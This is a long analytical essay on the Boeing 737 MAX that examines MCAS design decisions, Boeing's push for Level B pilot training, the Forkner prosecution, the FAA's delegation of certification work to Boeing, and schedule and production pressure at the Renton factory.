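*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, says that business pressure caused Boeing to suppress many safety activities around MCAS. The documents support this for only some of the decisions.

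The clearest evidence is from 2013, when Boeing staff planned to present MCAS outside the company as an addition to the speed trim system because, according to the minutes, a new function might mean more certification work and more training. An engineer also complained that managers had rejected synthetic airspeed, a system that could have cross-checked the vanes, because of its cost and possible effect on training.

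The emails and minutes about the single vane do not mention cost, schedule or training as a reason for it. The training goal does not explain it well either. In 2012 Boeing decided against a separate cockpit light for MCAS failures and let the existing "speed trim fail" light cover them. An MCAS that shut down when the vanes disagreed could have used that light, and pilots would have needed little extra training. It seems more likely that MCAS took its single channel from the speed trim system and that nobody reconsidered this after Boeing removed the g-force trigger.

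The four-second assumption also looks like an ordinary error, since Boeing told the NTSB that it used the same assumptions about pilots on all its models. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that, for MCAS, Boeing had not followed its own instructions to remove a hazard, or protect against it in the design, before relying on the crew.

The June 2016 meeting is harder to judge. Boeing was nine months from certification, and a redesign or more test flights would have taken time. The participants gave technical reasons, and the minutes do not show whether the schedule made those reasons easier to accept.

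Teal, the chief engineer, approved the redesign of MCAS along with Leverkuhn. He told House committee staff that when he signed off on MCAS he did not know that it relied on one vane, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to stop a runaway. He also said that no engineers reported directly to him, because they answered to the heads of their own disciplines. He did know about the training goal. In May 2013 he had sent senior managers a list of 14 open issues, including the risk that autopilot changes required by the addition of MCAS would push pilot training beyond Level B, which needs no flight simulator. Engineers raised the question about the single vane only in emails to each other.

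## Why did pilots get no simulator training and no mention of MCAS?

The training limit Teal was protecting in 2013 began as a promise to airlines. Pilots who already fly one version of an aircraft need only "differences training" to fly another, and the FAA grades that training from A to E. Level A is for differences that barely affect how pilots operate the aircraft. Pilots can read a bulletin or marked pages of the manual, and nobody checks that they have. Level B is for changes that alter procedures only slightly, and pilots take a lecture or a computer course and a short test. Larcker and Tayan summarise Levels C to E as training in a simulator or in flight, with Level E requiring a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself.

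### What simulator time would have cost

There were few full flight simulators, which are replica cockpits on moving platforms, for the MAX. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that in January 2020, nearly three years after certification, there were 34 in the world, of which Southwest had three for almost 10,000 pilots and American had one for the 4,200 pilots who flew its 737s. If each pair of pilots had needed a single three-hour session, Southwest's simulators would have taken about eight months to train them all, running 20 hours a day and doing nothing else. Pilots could not have flown the MAX until they had completed their session, but the airlines wanted to roster the same pilot on an NG and a MAX in one day.

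In December 2011, four months after the MAX launch, Boeing agreed to pay Southwest $1 million for every MAX it delivered to the airline if Southwest's pilots could not fly the NG and the MAX interchangeably, for any reason. If the FAA required a simulator or more than ten hours of training, Boeing would also cover the direct training costs beyond ten hours. Larcker and Tayan describe the clause more narrowly, as a price cut that simulator training would trigger, but the House committee worked from a letter it received from Southwest. The committee put Boeing's exposure at nearly $400 million. That total must include 115 aircraft on which Southwest held only options, so the figure for delivered aircraft and firm orders was nearer $280 million.

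Boeing did not settle the MAX's configuration until 2013, so when it promised airlines that their pilots would not need to learn much, its engineers did not yet know how much the plane would change.

By 2014 Boeing was using the promise of no simulator training to sell the MAX. In March it showed Ethiopian Airlines slides that limited training to Level B, with a small note that this was pending certification. In July Boeing (2014) announced, without that caveat, that pilots certified on the NG "will not require a simulator course". The announcement was about its choice of a supplier for MAX simulators, which it wanted for airlines new to the 737. The FAA had not agreed to this training claim and would not rule on it for another two years. In April 2015 an employee of Rockwell Collins, an avionics supplier, wrote to the agency to ask whether it had an agreement with Boeing that allowed the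 claim.

Much of Boeing's work to secure Level B fell to Mark Forkner, a technical pilot on the 737 from 2011 and its chief technical pilot from 2015. He dealt with the FAA officials who would set the training. In December 2014 he told a colleague that if Boeing lost Level B, the blame would land "squarely on my shoulders". Two months later he emailed Leverkuhn and Teal to ask them to intervene with the FAA, whose evaluators refused to commit to a training level before their tests in late 2016. He warned that anything above Level B would be "unrecoverable" for some early customers because there were too few simulators. Teal told the House committee that losing Level B "was never really a concern", which is hard to reconcile with that email or with Teal's own list of risks from 2013.

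### What the goal changed on the aircraft

The committee concluded that the ban on simulator training limited what engineers could add. Its main example is synthetic airspeed, a system that estimates the aircraft's speed from other measurements, which Boeing turned down in 2013. It might have shown the accident crews which of two disagreeing airspeeds to believe. The example is only suggestive, because cost also counted against the system, and it would not have stopped MCAS unless Boeing had connected the two.

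The goal of Level B training also influenced the drafting of pilot checklists. In July 2014, while working on them with a colleague, Forkner advised taking the path with the least risk to Level B, which meant presenting one trimming technique as a basic skill that any pilot would find intuitive. The colleague feared that it was no longer intuitive for younger pilots or those who relied too much on automation. Forkner replied that this was probably true, "but it's the box we're painted into with the Level B training requirements". Four years later, two crews had to rely on trimming to control their aircraft.

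### How MCAS left the manuals

A similar worry led to the June 2013 plan to describe MCAS as part of the speed trim system. An entry in Boeing's compliance database from that May gave the problem as "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost" and included a proposal to look into dropping the name MCAS. The team kept the name for internal use and agreed to make its presentation to European regulators match the plan. An authorized representative, whose job was to act for the FAA, approved the plan.

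Boeing denies that this amounted to hiding MCAS. Its lawyers told the committee in September 2020 that employees had repeatedly named MCAS to regulators and customers and had called it new. The committee accepts that they did, that MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system, and that no senior official attended the 2013 meeting. Southwest, for example, was told about MCAS in July 2014, when Forkner and a colleague gave the airline a 75-page presentation. Two slides explained that the software would push the nose down by itself near a stall. But those slides described the mild first version, and the information did not reach Southwest's pilots.

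On 30 March 2016, a few hours after Leverkuhn and Teal approved the redesign that made MCAS more powerful, Forkner emailed the FAA to ask for its removal from the pilots' operations manual and training material. He wrote that MCAS was "completely transparent to the flight crew", meaning that they would not notice it, and that it operated only far outside normal flight. This had been a fair description of the first version, but the redesign had made it out of date. The FAA official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. In January 2017 Forkner also asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the tables that list the differences between the NG and the MAX.

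The manual omitted MCAS but described an alert that most aircraft could not display. Boeing had learned in 2017 that the message for disagreeing AOA vanes appeared only on aircraft with an optional AOA display, which more than 80% of the fleet lacked. It drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, and the manual it supplied to Lion Air in August 2018 still showed a picture of the alert. After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA both decided that the missing alert was not a safety issue, but on flight 043 a working alert could have pointed the crew, and then the engineers in Jakarta, towards the vane.

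Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of the crashes, told Congress that the company meant to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft, not to educate them on the details of its systems. Leaving out detail is generally sensible, because a manual that explains everything makes the important parts hard to find, but the 2013 minutes give a different reason for playing down MCAS. They cite its effect on certification and training and do not mention overloaded pilots.

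KNKT also noted that calling MCAS speed trim could confuse crews, because speed trim already moved the stabilizer without a command. A crew that knew only about speed trim could mistake an MCAS activation for something normal. MCAS moved the stabilizer faster, but nobody had told the pilots to look for the difference. Three months after Lion Air 610, Boeing was still telling the FAA that its rationale for omitting MCAS from the training material "remains valid". By October 2019 it had changed its position, and Hamilton told Congress that Boeing would add the information because pilots wanted it.

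### The FAA's change of mind

The FAA office that set the training, the Seattle Aircraft Evaluation Group, had expected to ask for more than Level B. On 10 May 2015 one of its officials wrote that computer-based training would probably be insufficient, and attached a memo listing six new or changed systems that might need more. The group thought at least two of them, direct lift control and a system that adjusted the aircraft's attitude for landing, would need a full flight simulator. A third, which warned of steep banks and formed part of the Roll Command Alerting System, might need one too. In the memo, the group also complained that Boeing had argued for three years that it could not meet the latest certification rules because of their effect on crew training.

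In November 2015, Forkner wrote that failing to get Level B for the roll alerting system would be a "planet-killer for the MAX", and that he would probably need support from the highest levels of Boeing against the FAA.

The memo did not list MCAS. The Seattle group knew MCAS as a narrow addition to the speed trim system and did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash.

According to the FAA's *737 FSB Report* (2022), the agency's evaluation board tested the proposed differences course for pilots moving from the 737-800, an NG model, to the MAX 8 in July and August 2016. On 17 August the FAA told Boeing that it had provisionally chosen Level B. It later estimated that pilots could finish the approved course in about two hours, under Teal's limit of 16. By then the FAA thought that Boeing had resolved its concerns about the listed systems. It may have been right, since none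 of the inquiries blamed those systems for either crash. The problem was that the evaluators lacked information about MCAS.

Forkner announced the result to 40 colleagues in an email with five exclamation marks in the subject line. A delighted colleague asked whether a pilot could now be away from the NG for 30 years and still jump into a MAX. In September Boeing gave Forkner's team an internal award for helping develop the Level B training.

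### Talking airlines out of simulators

The FAA's decision mainly affected American airlines, and foreign airlines and regulators could still ask for more training. In March 2017 a Boeing sales director passed on a customer's question about training costs. Forkner answered that there would be no simulator training for pilots moving from the NG, and that Boeing would "go face to face with any regulator" who tried to require it.

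That June, a customer was considering a three-hour simulator session for its pilots. Forkner told the airline that once the engines were running, the only procedural difference between the two models was that the MAX's landing gear handle had no "off" position. He called the session unnecessary and a burden on the airline's operation. The committee found that he talked one airline out of a simulator requirement that month. The published emails omit the customer's name, but it was very probably Lion Air, which lost an aircraft to MCAS 16 months later. On 5 June, the day the emails began, Forkner complained in an instant message that Lion Air might want a simulator, "maybe because of their own stupidity", and that he was scrambling to undo it.

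In December Forkner boasted to a colleague that he had made another foreign airline feel stupid for asking about extra training, and that he saved Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$". Leverkuhn and Teal told the committee that they had known nothing of these messages, and Forkner reported through a different part of the company. Boeing apologised for the messages in January 2020 and called their language inconsistent with its values. The committee read them as a blunt statement of what management wanted, and the award Boeing had given his team supports that reading.

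Leverkuhn and Teal also defended the goal itself on safety grounds. Leverkuhn described a pilot who flies an NG from Houston to Kansas City and then a MAX on to Detroit, and who should not have to keep remembering which aircraft it is. Teal said that the conversation was about safety and that the cost of differences training was minor. Pilots who switch between two nearly identical aircraft can slip into the habits of the wrong one, so this is a reasonable argument for building the MAX like the NG. It does not justify withholding from pilots the ways in which the MAX still behaved differently.

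### Forkner's trial

Prosecutors later treated the omission of MCAS as one man's fraud. In *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Texas accused Forkner of deceiving the FAA's training evaluators and scheming to obtain tens of millions of dollars for Boeing from its American airline customers. According to *The Boeing 737MAX Criminal Trial* (2022), a set of slides by his defence lawyers, Gerger Hennessy Martin, the government argued that he had learned of the March 2016 redesign and should have told the FAA. The defence argued that he had not, that the FAA knew anyway, and that the change was immaterial. To show that he knew, the prosecution relied on an online chat and a phone call.

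The indictment had six counts. The judge dismissed two, which concerned false statements about an aircraft part, because software such as MCAS did not meet the law's definition of a part. On 23 March 2022 the jury acquitted Forkner of the remaining four, all for wire fraud, after less than two hours, according to CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA*. His lawyers had called him a scapegoat for Boeing and FAA officials trying to avoid blame, as Koenig (2022) reported in *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA*. The aviation magazine *Flying* reported that one juror blamed poor communication at the company and the regulator more than any deceit by Forkner. Prosecutors charged nobody else at Boeing, though the company had settled its own case.

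The verdict leaves open when Forkner learned of the redesign. It is consistent with the House committee's finding of no evidence that anyone had told him by the time he emailed the FAA. Leverkuhn and Teal both believed that someone should have told him, but neither was certain that anyone had. If Forkner did not know, the explanation is more troubling than a lie would be. That would mean that on the same day Boeing expanded the powers of a flight-control system, the employee who described that system to the regulator got it removed from the manual based on the old design. Preventing this would have required a procedure linking the two decisions, and Boeing evidently had none that worked.

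### Would a simulator have saved them?

On 7 January 2020, with the MAX grounded for ten months, Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots before the aircraft flew again. By then the grounding was costing Boeing far more than the Southwest clause could have. AIN (2020) noted that Boeing and the FAA had resisted such a requirement for months. Boeing cited changes to the aircraft and the results of tests. The tests had involved a small number of pilots (meadowlakeNOW, *Boeing now saying pilots need simulator training for 737 Max*, 2020), and The New York Times reported that pilots in the tests had not used the right procedures for emergencies.

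Simulator training in 2017 might not have prevented the crashes. Instructors build a session from the manual and the list of differences, and MCAS was in neither. The Seattle group wanted pilots to practise the systems in its memo, so a crew could have spent three hours on steep banks and landings without seeing the stabilizer run away on a false vane reading. The simulators also had faults. In February 2018 a Boeing employee counted 180 open defect reports on the one at London Gatwick. Boeing has since said that its MAX simulators work effectively.

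Training on the failure itself would have helped much more. Mica Endsley, a human factors specialist and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that pilots should have experienced MCAS, its failures and the recovery from them in something like a simulator. The Ethiopian flight shows why written guidance was not enough. After the first crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on nose-down trim caused by false AOA readings. The bulletin did not mention MCAS, but a separate message four days later did. The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches, but too late to be able to turn the hand wheel. A session that reproduced the load on that wheel could have taught them to trim first and then cut power to the trim motor.

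A simulator requirement might have helped more by changing Boeing's incentives. If the FAA had insisted in 2016 on simulator sessions for the roll alert alone, Boeing would have lost Level B and owed Southwest the payments whatever the manual contained. Mentioning MCAS would then have added very little cost.

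## How much of the aircraft did Boeing certify itself?

Forkner had to persuade FAA staff to accept Level B training. On most other questions about the MAX, Boeing employees decided whether the design met the FAA's rules. In November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing was responsible for 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans, which set out how a manufacturer will show that each part of a design complies.

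### Who acted for the FAA

A manufacturer must show that its aircraft meets the rules, and the FAA must find that it does. The agency lacks the staff to make every finding itself, so for more than 50 years it has authorised qualified people in industry to make some. Authorities in other countries do the same, because a manufacturer's engineers know its products best.

About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work as authorized representatives. Boeing paid and supervised them and, under rules the FAA adopted in 2005, also chose them. Under the older system, the FAA had appointed each person, known as a designated engineering representative, and assigned each one a regular contact at the agency. The new system, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), gave authority to the company instead of to individuals. It also put Boeing managers and advisers between the representatives and the FAA's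 specialists, partly to reduce the number of questions that reached the specialists. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's procedures let representatives contact the FAA only to clarify how to show compliance, which left them no open channel for raising concerns.

A former Boeing engineer who had served under both systems told The Seattle Times that representatives under the old one knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. He may have remembered the old system as stricter than it was. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes a case in which the FAA began to doubt a representative's work in 1997 but did not end the appointment until 2001.

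The FAA's Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office in Seattle supervised the 1,500 representatives. It had 45 staff, of whom 24 were engineers and six were senior engineers, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. The Transportation Department's Inspector General counted 42 staff and 23 engineers. There were roughly 60 representatives for each engineer, and the engineers also had their own certification work. The office assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's five airliner families, and some of these staff were new to the job.

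### From 28 plans to 79

The FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing in 2013, at the start of the work, and 79 of 91 in November 2016, near the end, according to Inspector General counts cited by the House committee. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put the initial share at about 40%, compared with the Inspector General's 32%, but agreed that the FAA delegated many more plans as the work went on.

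These numbers are only a rough measure of Boeing's role because they count every plan equally, whatever the risk of the system it covers. A high share was also normal in the industry. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. However, the reviewers thought it unusual that Boeing could accept the plans themselves, and so help decide what would count as evidence.

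The kind of work the FAA delegated matters more than the amount. ODA was supposed to give manufacturers the well-understood, low-risk items and leave the agency with anything new or critical to safety. Two plans covered MCAS, one for the stabilizer and one for the automatic flight controls. In April 2015 the FAA retained approval of the stabilizer safety analysis, but in December 2016 it accepted Boeing's latest version and delegated the approval. In January 2017 it rejected a draft of the automatic flight controls analysis because some information needed correcting, and in the same reply it let Boeing approve the corrected version. Boeing therefore had final approval of both analyses, and the FAA certified the aircraft two months later.

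### An amendment to a 1967 design

The FAA approved the MAX as the twelfth variation on the 737 it had first certified in 1967. Under the changed product rule of 2000, a manufacturer can apply to amend an existing certificate, and the FAA decides which safety rules written since the original approval apply to the new version. If the changes are significant, the affected parts must meet current rules by default. The manufacturer can ask for an exception for areas the change does not affect, or where meeting the newer rule would not materially improve safety or would be impractical.

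In June 2012 Boeing gave the FAA a list of 201 significant changes from the 737 NG. There were 94 to the aircraft's systems, 56 to the airframe, 36 to the engines and related parts, and 15 to the payload. MCAS appeared briefly among the software changes. The FAA ruled that July that the MAX as a whole was a significant change, so current rules applied unless Boeing won an exception. (After the crashes, an FAA web page described the changes from the NG as minor.)

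The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the changed product rule, which worked for individual changes but did not adequately cover their combined effect on the aircraft or the crew. The reviewers also found no criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support newer safety requirements, so Boeing could keep amending the 737's 1967 certificate indefinitely.

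Boeing's most important exception was for cockpit warnings. Since 1982, newly certified airliners have commonly had an Engine Indicating and Crew Alerting System (EICAS) or an equivalent, which displays faults and helps pilots prioritize them. The 737 had none, and its alerts did not meet the current rule. In June 2012 a Boeing employee presented the options to colleagues, saying that full compliance would bring "considerable program cost and schedule risk" and significantly affect pilot training. The employee proposed arguing that compliance was impractical because its cost was out of proportion to the safety gain. The plan was to get help from Boeing's finance staff on "how to structure our cost story", and "buy-in" from the authorized representatives.

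The FAA noted in February 2014 that it and Boeing might disagree about the reasons for an exception, but it granted one. One of the reasons was to keep the cockpit like those of other 737s. The rule lets a manufacturer cite cost when it asks for an exception, so Boeing's request was not improper. Some experts told The Seattle Times that the alerting system might have reduced the confusion on the accident flights. It would not have stopped MCAS, however, and could have identified MCAS as the cause only if Boeing had written a message for it.

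### Who at the FAA knew about MCAS

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but after the March 2016 redesign its offices knew different things:

- The Seattle Aircraft Evaluation Group knew only the mild first version.
- The Boeing oversight office did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. Boeing had neither told it nor updated the certification plans.
- Test pilots at the FAA's Seattle Aircraft Certification Office did know, because the redesign affected flight tests in which they took part. They did not tell the other two offices.

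Nobody at the FAA was in charge of the whole certification. The House committee thinks this contributed to the failure, and I think the delegation figures alone cannot explain it. The FAA retained approval of both MCAS safety analyses for at least eight months after the redesign, yet its oversight office did not know about the redesign. Retaining more plans would have helped only if Boeing had updated them or someone had asked about design changes.

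The FAA writes "issue papers" on design features that need special attention. It wrote 88 on the MAX, including four on flight controls, but none on MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA staff who fully understood MCAS would have required one, because MCAS used the stabilizer to change how the control column felt, which the stabilizer had not done before. The paper would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the hinged surface that the column moves. The reviewers had the benefit of hindsight, since they were writing after the accident crews had encountered this flaw. Boeing presented MCAS as part of the speed trim system, which made an issue paper less likely.

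The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), by the Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process, was less critical of the FAA. According to Aviation Today's *737 MAX Special Committee Report Seeks FAA Workforce, Design Review Improvements* (2020), the committee found that the FAA had kept the approval of MCAS and delegated it only after "several years of design review and discussion". This fits the dates of the handovers. But for most of those years the FAA was reviewing the first version of MCAS, and the office responsible did not learn of the second version from the discussions.

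Some of Boeing's representatives doubted that the system was working. In February 2016 one of them complained in an email that some Boeing groups described their testing plans in great detail while others gave no detail. The representative described a "crisis in confidence" and had no confidence that the FAA understood what it was accepting or that the representatives were right to concur.

The House committee found four cases in which representatives knew something important about the MAX and did not tell the FAA. These included the test pilot's ten-second reaction and the AOA alert that did not work. The committee acknowledges that not all of these omissions broke FAA rules or guidance. Representatives were responsible for judging compliance, and no rule required anyone to report a doubt that colleagues had already explained away.

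### When FAA managers overruled their specialists

In other cases the FAA's specialists had the information, but their managers overruled them. On the MAX, this happened over the cable that controls the rudder. If an engine breaks apart, fragments can cut through nearby controls, as happened in 1989 when a DC-10 lost its hydraulic lines and crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, killing 112 people. FAA rules require designers to minimise this hazard. In 1997 the agency accepted the 737 NG's cable but warned Boeing that it would review the cable again if the aircraft got new engines.

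The MAX had new engines but kept a vulnerable cable. In 2016 FAA managers offered Boeing a way to comply without changing the design, and at least six specialists refused to sign the paper describing it. A review board convened a panel of experts, which concluded in January 2017 that the proposal did not meet the minimum level of safety. The responsible manager replied that the certification had followed all rules and procedures, and closed the matter. The House committee counted at least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts, who had recommended against accepting the proposal. The cable played no part in either crash.

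The other two cases concern the 787. Its wings are largely carbon fibre, which conducts electricity poorly, so Boeing had put copper foil on part of them to spread the current from lightning strikes and help keep the fuel from igniting. Boeing decided that the foil was unnecessary and built about 40 sets of wings without it before the FAA had approved the change. The FAA's Boeing oversight office rejected the change on 22 February 2019. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later, nine days before the Ethiopian crash. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told committee staff that a manufacturer may build what it likes at its own financial risk as long as it does not deliver an unapproved aircraft, which Boeing did not do. One FAA official saw it as a way to game the system, since the finished wings made it harder for the FAA to refuse.

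The earlier dispute was about the 787's lithium batteries. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, testified that a colleague had proposed a steel container for them during certification, and that managers had left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who decided against it. After two batteries failed in January 2013, one of them catching fire, the FAA grounded the 787 and then required a steel container. Of the three disputes, this is the only one where it is clear who was right. Managers are entitled to overrule specialists, who can be too cautious, and the committee looked for cases where the managers might have been wrong.

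### What the two surveys measured

Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016, while the MAX was being certified, and a whistleblower gave the results to the House committee. Of those who responded, 39% reported undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee writes in one place that the 39% experienced undue pressure and in another that they perceived "potential" undue pressure, a weaker finding. Teal and Leverkuhn knew of the survey and told the committee that they did not consider pressure a significant problem.

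In a settlement covering 13 enforcement investigations, which took effect in January 2016, the FAA required that the two most senior people in Boeing's ODA organisation not advocate for the company. In November 2018 it opened a formal action, unrelated to the Lion Air crash, over pressure on representatives. Boeing asked for three extensions before it replied, and the FAA did not accept its reply.

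The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, surveyed the FAA's aviation safety staff for the agency between October 2019 and February 2020. In the House committee's summary, 43% of respondents said that the FAA delegated too much to industry. Elsewhere the committee reports the same 43% as saying that the FAA did not delegate "appropriately", which could mean something slightly different. Among staff in the service that certifies aircraft, the figure was 54%, and 56% thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only 1,814 of 7,147 staff replied, and they did so while the MAX was grounded and the FAA was under investigation. People with grievances may have been more likely to answer. However, 71% of respondents thought that their immediate manager supported safety.

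Boeing's survey is the better evidence about the MAX. It came before the crashes, and it asked the people who were doing the work.

### Was the FAA captured?

Regulatory capture means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The House committee used the term and called the FAA's weak oversight its "pernicious result". The best evidence of capture is that FAA managers overruled the agency's own specialists. Capture explains the rudder cable better than it explains MCAS, because managers could not side with Boeing on a question nobody had asked them. The FAA's offices did not know enough about MCAS, and too few staff and poor communication are enough to explain that.

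According to Aviation Week's *FAA Certification Needs Tweaks, Not Overhaul, Special Committee Says*, the Special Committee concluded that neither delegation nor the certification process was broken, and that amended designs are not inherently less safe than new ones. The U.S. Department of Transportation listed "continued use and enhancement" of delegation among its recommendations. Defenders of the system could also point out that US airlines had one passenger death in roughly 90 million flights between 2010 and 2018. Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator from Washington state, told the Transportation Secretary the next day that the report fell short, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell to Chao* (2020).

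The Special Committee's most disputed finding was about approving the MAX under the 737's 1967 certificate. The committee asked a wide range of experts whether approving the MAX as a new type would have brought more scrutiny or a safer aircraft, and reported that all of them said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX wrote to the Senate that this was "utterly incorrect", because a new type would have had to meet the later rules, including the one on crew alerts.

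I think both are partly right. As a new type, the MAX could not have used the exceptions in the changed product rule, so its cockpit would probably have had better alerts. But the FAA might still have missed the problems with MCAS. The 787 was a new type, and Boeing's chief engineer on it called its certification the most extensive in the company's history. The NTSB still found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of a battery fire and that the FAA's review had missed the omission, much as happened with MCAS.

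The inquiries agreed more about the gaps in the changed product rule than their conclusions suggest. The Special Committee also wanted the FAA to consider how a change interacts with the rest of the aircraft and how several changes add up over time. The Department of Transportation Inspector General's 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, took a position between the two camps. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS and the structure of Boeing's ODA did not make its staff adequately independent. Congress had passed a reform law two months earlier, but the Inspector General still thought that "much work remains", as Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. The recommendation to update the changed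 product rule was still open in mid-2026.

### Did competition weaken this barrier?

Most of the system was in place before Airbus launched the A320neo in December 2010. The FAA had created ODA in 2005 and finished introducing it in 2009, and the changed product rule was older still. The 787 went through certification under ODA too, and the FAA approved it in August 2011, days before Boeing's board approved the MAX. The neo therefore cannot explain why the FAA missed the battery problem. (The delayed 787 did have commercial pressures of its own.)

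The FAA also knew of weaknesses before the MAX programme had properly begun. In November 2011 the Inspector General reported that the agency had not adequately trained its engineers for their enforcement duties under ODA, and that some offices did not track company representatives who performed poorly.

The number of delegated MAX plans grew by 51 in about three years after the A320neo. Competition could explain the increase, but so could the ordinary course of a programme, in which the FAA hands over items as its questions are answered. The House committee attributes it to a shortage of FAA staff. There is more direct evidence of schedule pressure on the 787. In a June 2019 memo, an FAA employee objected that managers were delegating a safety assessment because the agency could not support Boeing's delivery schedule. Nothing as explicit has come out about the MCAS analyses.

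Competition had a clearer effect on what Boeing asked for. The 2012 presentation on crew alerts gave cost, schedule and training as reasons to seek an exception, and the race with the A320neo had tightened all three constraints. A rule already accepted cost as an argument, so on the available evidence, competition led Boeing to use an existing weakness in this barrier more than it created a new one.

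Industry lobbying might change that judgement, because manufacturers pressed for a lighter process while the MAX was in development. A 2012 law required the FAA to work with industry on its certification procedures. The agency set up a committee to do this, chaired jointly by Bahrami, then an FAA manager, and a Boeing employee who worked on the company's ODA. The committee's recommendations led the FAA to expand ODA. In 2015 industry representatives told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the programme needed to grow further, while unions said that the FAA already had too few people to oversee the existing ODA representatives. In February 2017, a month before the MAX's approval, unions warned that a planned reorganisation would cut FAA engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60%. The reorganisation took effect that July, too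 late to affect the MAX. These records show that industry wanted more delegation and faster approvals, but not that it won them by invoking competition with Airbus.

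## What did schedule pressure change?

Boeing promised the MAX for 2017 and kept to that date. Airbus delivered the first A320neo in January 2016, the month the MAX first flew, and the MAX entered service 16 months later. Plenty of evidence shows that the schedule put pressure on the people who designed and built the MAX, but less of it concerns what went wrong on the two flights that crashed.

### The countdown clocks

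Boeing put countdown clocks in the conference room where the programme's managers held performance reviews and technical review boards. The clocks counted down to the first time the aircraft's power was switched on and to its first flight. Leverkuhn told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that he had wanted the clocks as an "excitement generator", and that one of the programme's mantras was "the value of a day". Teal remembered them as a way to keep everyone on schedule. After the first flight, Boeing gave Teal restricted shares, partly to thank him for keeping the programme on time.

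Most large engineering projects have deadlines and reward people for meeting them, so this evidence is weaker than it seems. Both milestones had also passed by the end of January 2016, two months before MCAS was redesigned and almost five months before the June meeting that left it unchanged. Certification was still ahead, and the people at that meeting may well have felt hurried, though this is an inference.

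Leverkuhn also told the committee that Boeing had sometimes rejected proposed changes because of schedule or cost, or because the aircraft did not need them. He gave no example. The best-documented rejection is of synthetic airspeed, which a March 2014 Boeing document had recommended for both the NG and the MAX as one of eight changes to prevent loss-of-control accidents. The reported reasons for rejecting it were cost and training, not schedule.

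Boeing employees' plainest complaints about the schedule date from 2018 and concern flight simulators. In April, one employee blamed a poor plan for the defects in the MAX simulators and wrote that the schedule had left no time to correct them. In May, another complained that managers were "ploughing forward" when a delay would have cost less. But the MAX had been in service for a year by then, and pilots moving from the 737 NG did not have to train in a simulator.

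### Warnings from the Renton factory

Strong sales, as well as the race to launch the MAX, put pressure on the factory at Renton, near Seattle, where Boeing assembles the 737. By October 2018 airlines had ordered nearly 4,700 MAXs, and the credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each one. The factory's output rose from 42 aircraft a month in 2014 to 47 in 2017 and 52 in 2018, and Boeing planned 57 for 2019.

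Suppliers could not keep up, so workers had to finish aircraft out of sequence when the missing parts arrived. On 9 June 2018 Edward Pierson, a senior manager at the factory and a retired naval officer, wrote to Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 programme. There were 38 unfinished aircraft outside the factory. He wrote that the workers were exhausted and that schedule pressure was leading some of them to bypass established processes, deliberately or not. He said he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane" and recommended stopping the line until the staff had caught up.

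Campbell replied the next morning that quality came first and schedule second. The two men met five weeks later. Pierson testified that he told Campbell the military would stop work in such conditions, and that Campbell answered that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Boeing did not slow the line. In September, a month after Pierson retired early, The Seattle Times reported that the factory was about 31,000 tasks behind, up from 26,600 about a week earlier. It also reported that managers had ruled out a pause because of the effect on suppliers, airlines and the share price.

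Witnesses and contemporary reporting tie the decision to keep the line running directly to schedule and money, but nobody has shown that it contributed to the crashes. Both accident aircraft, the 172nd and 239th MAXs Boeing built, seem to have come off the line shortly after Pierson's warnings. In February 2019 he told Boeing's lawyers that production mistakes might have affected the first aircraft, though he acknowledged that he knew of no specific fault. The House committee found no evidence that the problems he identified contributed to either crash, and KNKT's nine contributing factors do not include the assembly of the aircraft. The faults in the two vanes also probably arose outside the factory, one from a repair shop's error and the other from a bird strike.

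Pierson's later letters reveal more about how Boeing handled warnings. He wrote to Muilenburg in December 2018 and to every member of the board on 19 February 2019, asking the directors to pass his concerns to the accident investigators. A company lawyer spoke to him, but the board did not reply. Muilenburg later testified that Boeing had added quality checks and reported back to Pierson, but Pierson said he never heard back.

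### The AOA Disagree alert

The alert that should have told crews about the faulty vane failed. It was meant to appear when the two vanes differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Boeing had made it standard on the 737 NG in 2006 at a customer's request, and carried it over to the MAX. The angle-of-attack (AOA) indicator, a dial that shows the angle itself, was a separate option.

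Rockwell Collins wrote the display software to Boeing's specification. The House committee pieced together how the alert came to depend on the dial:

- In January 2014 a joint review by the two companies produced a requirement that tied the alert to the optional indicator.
- In November 2014, after Collins had asked for clarification, Boeing said that the two should be separate. Collins delivered software that followed this instruction in early 2015.
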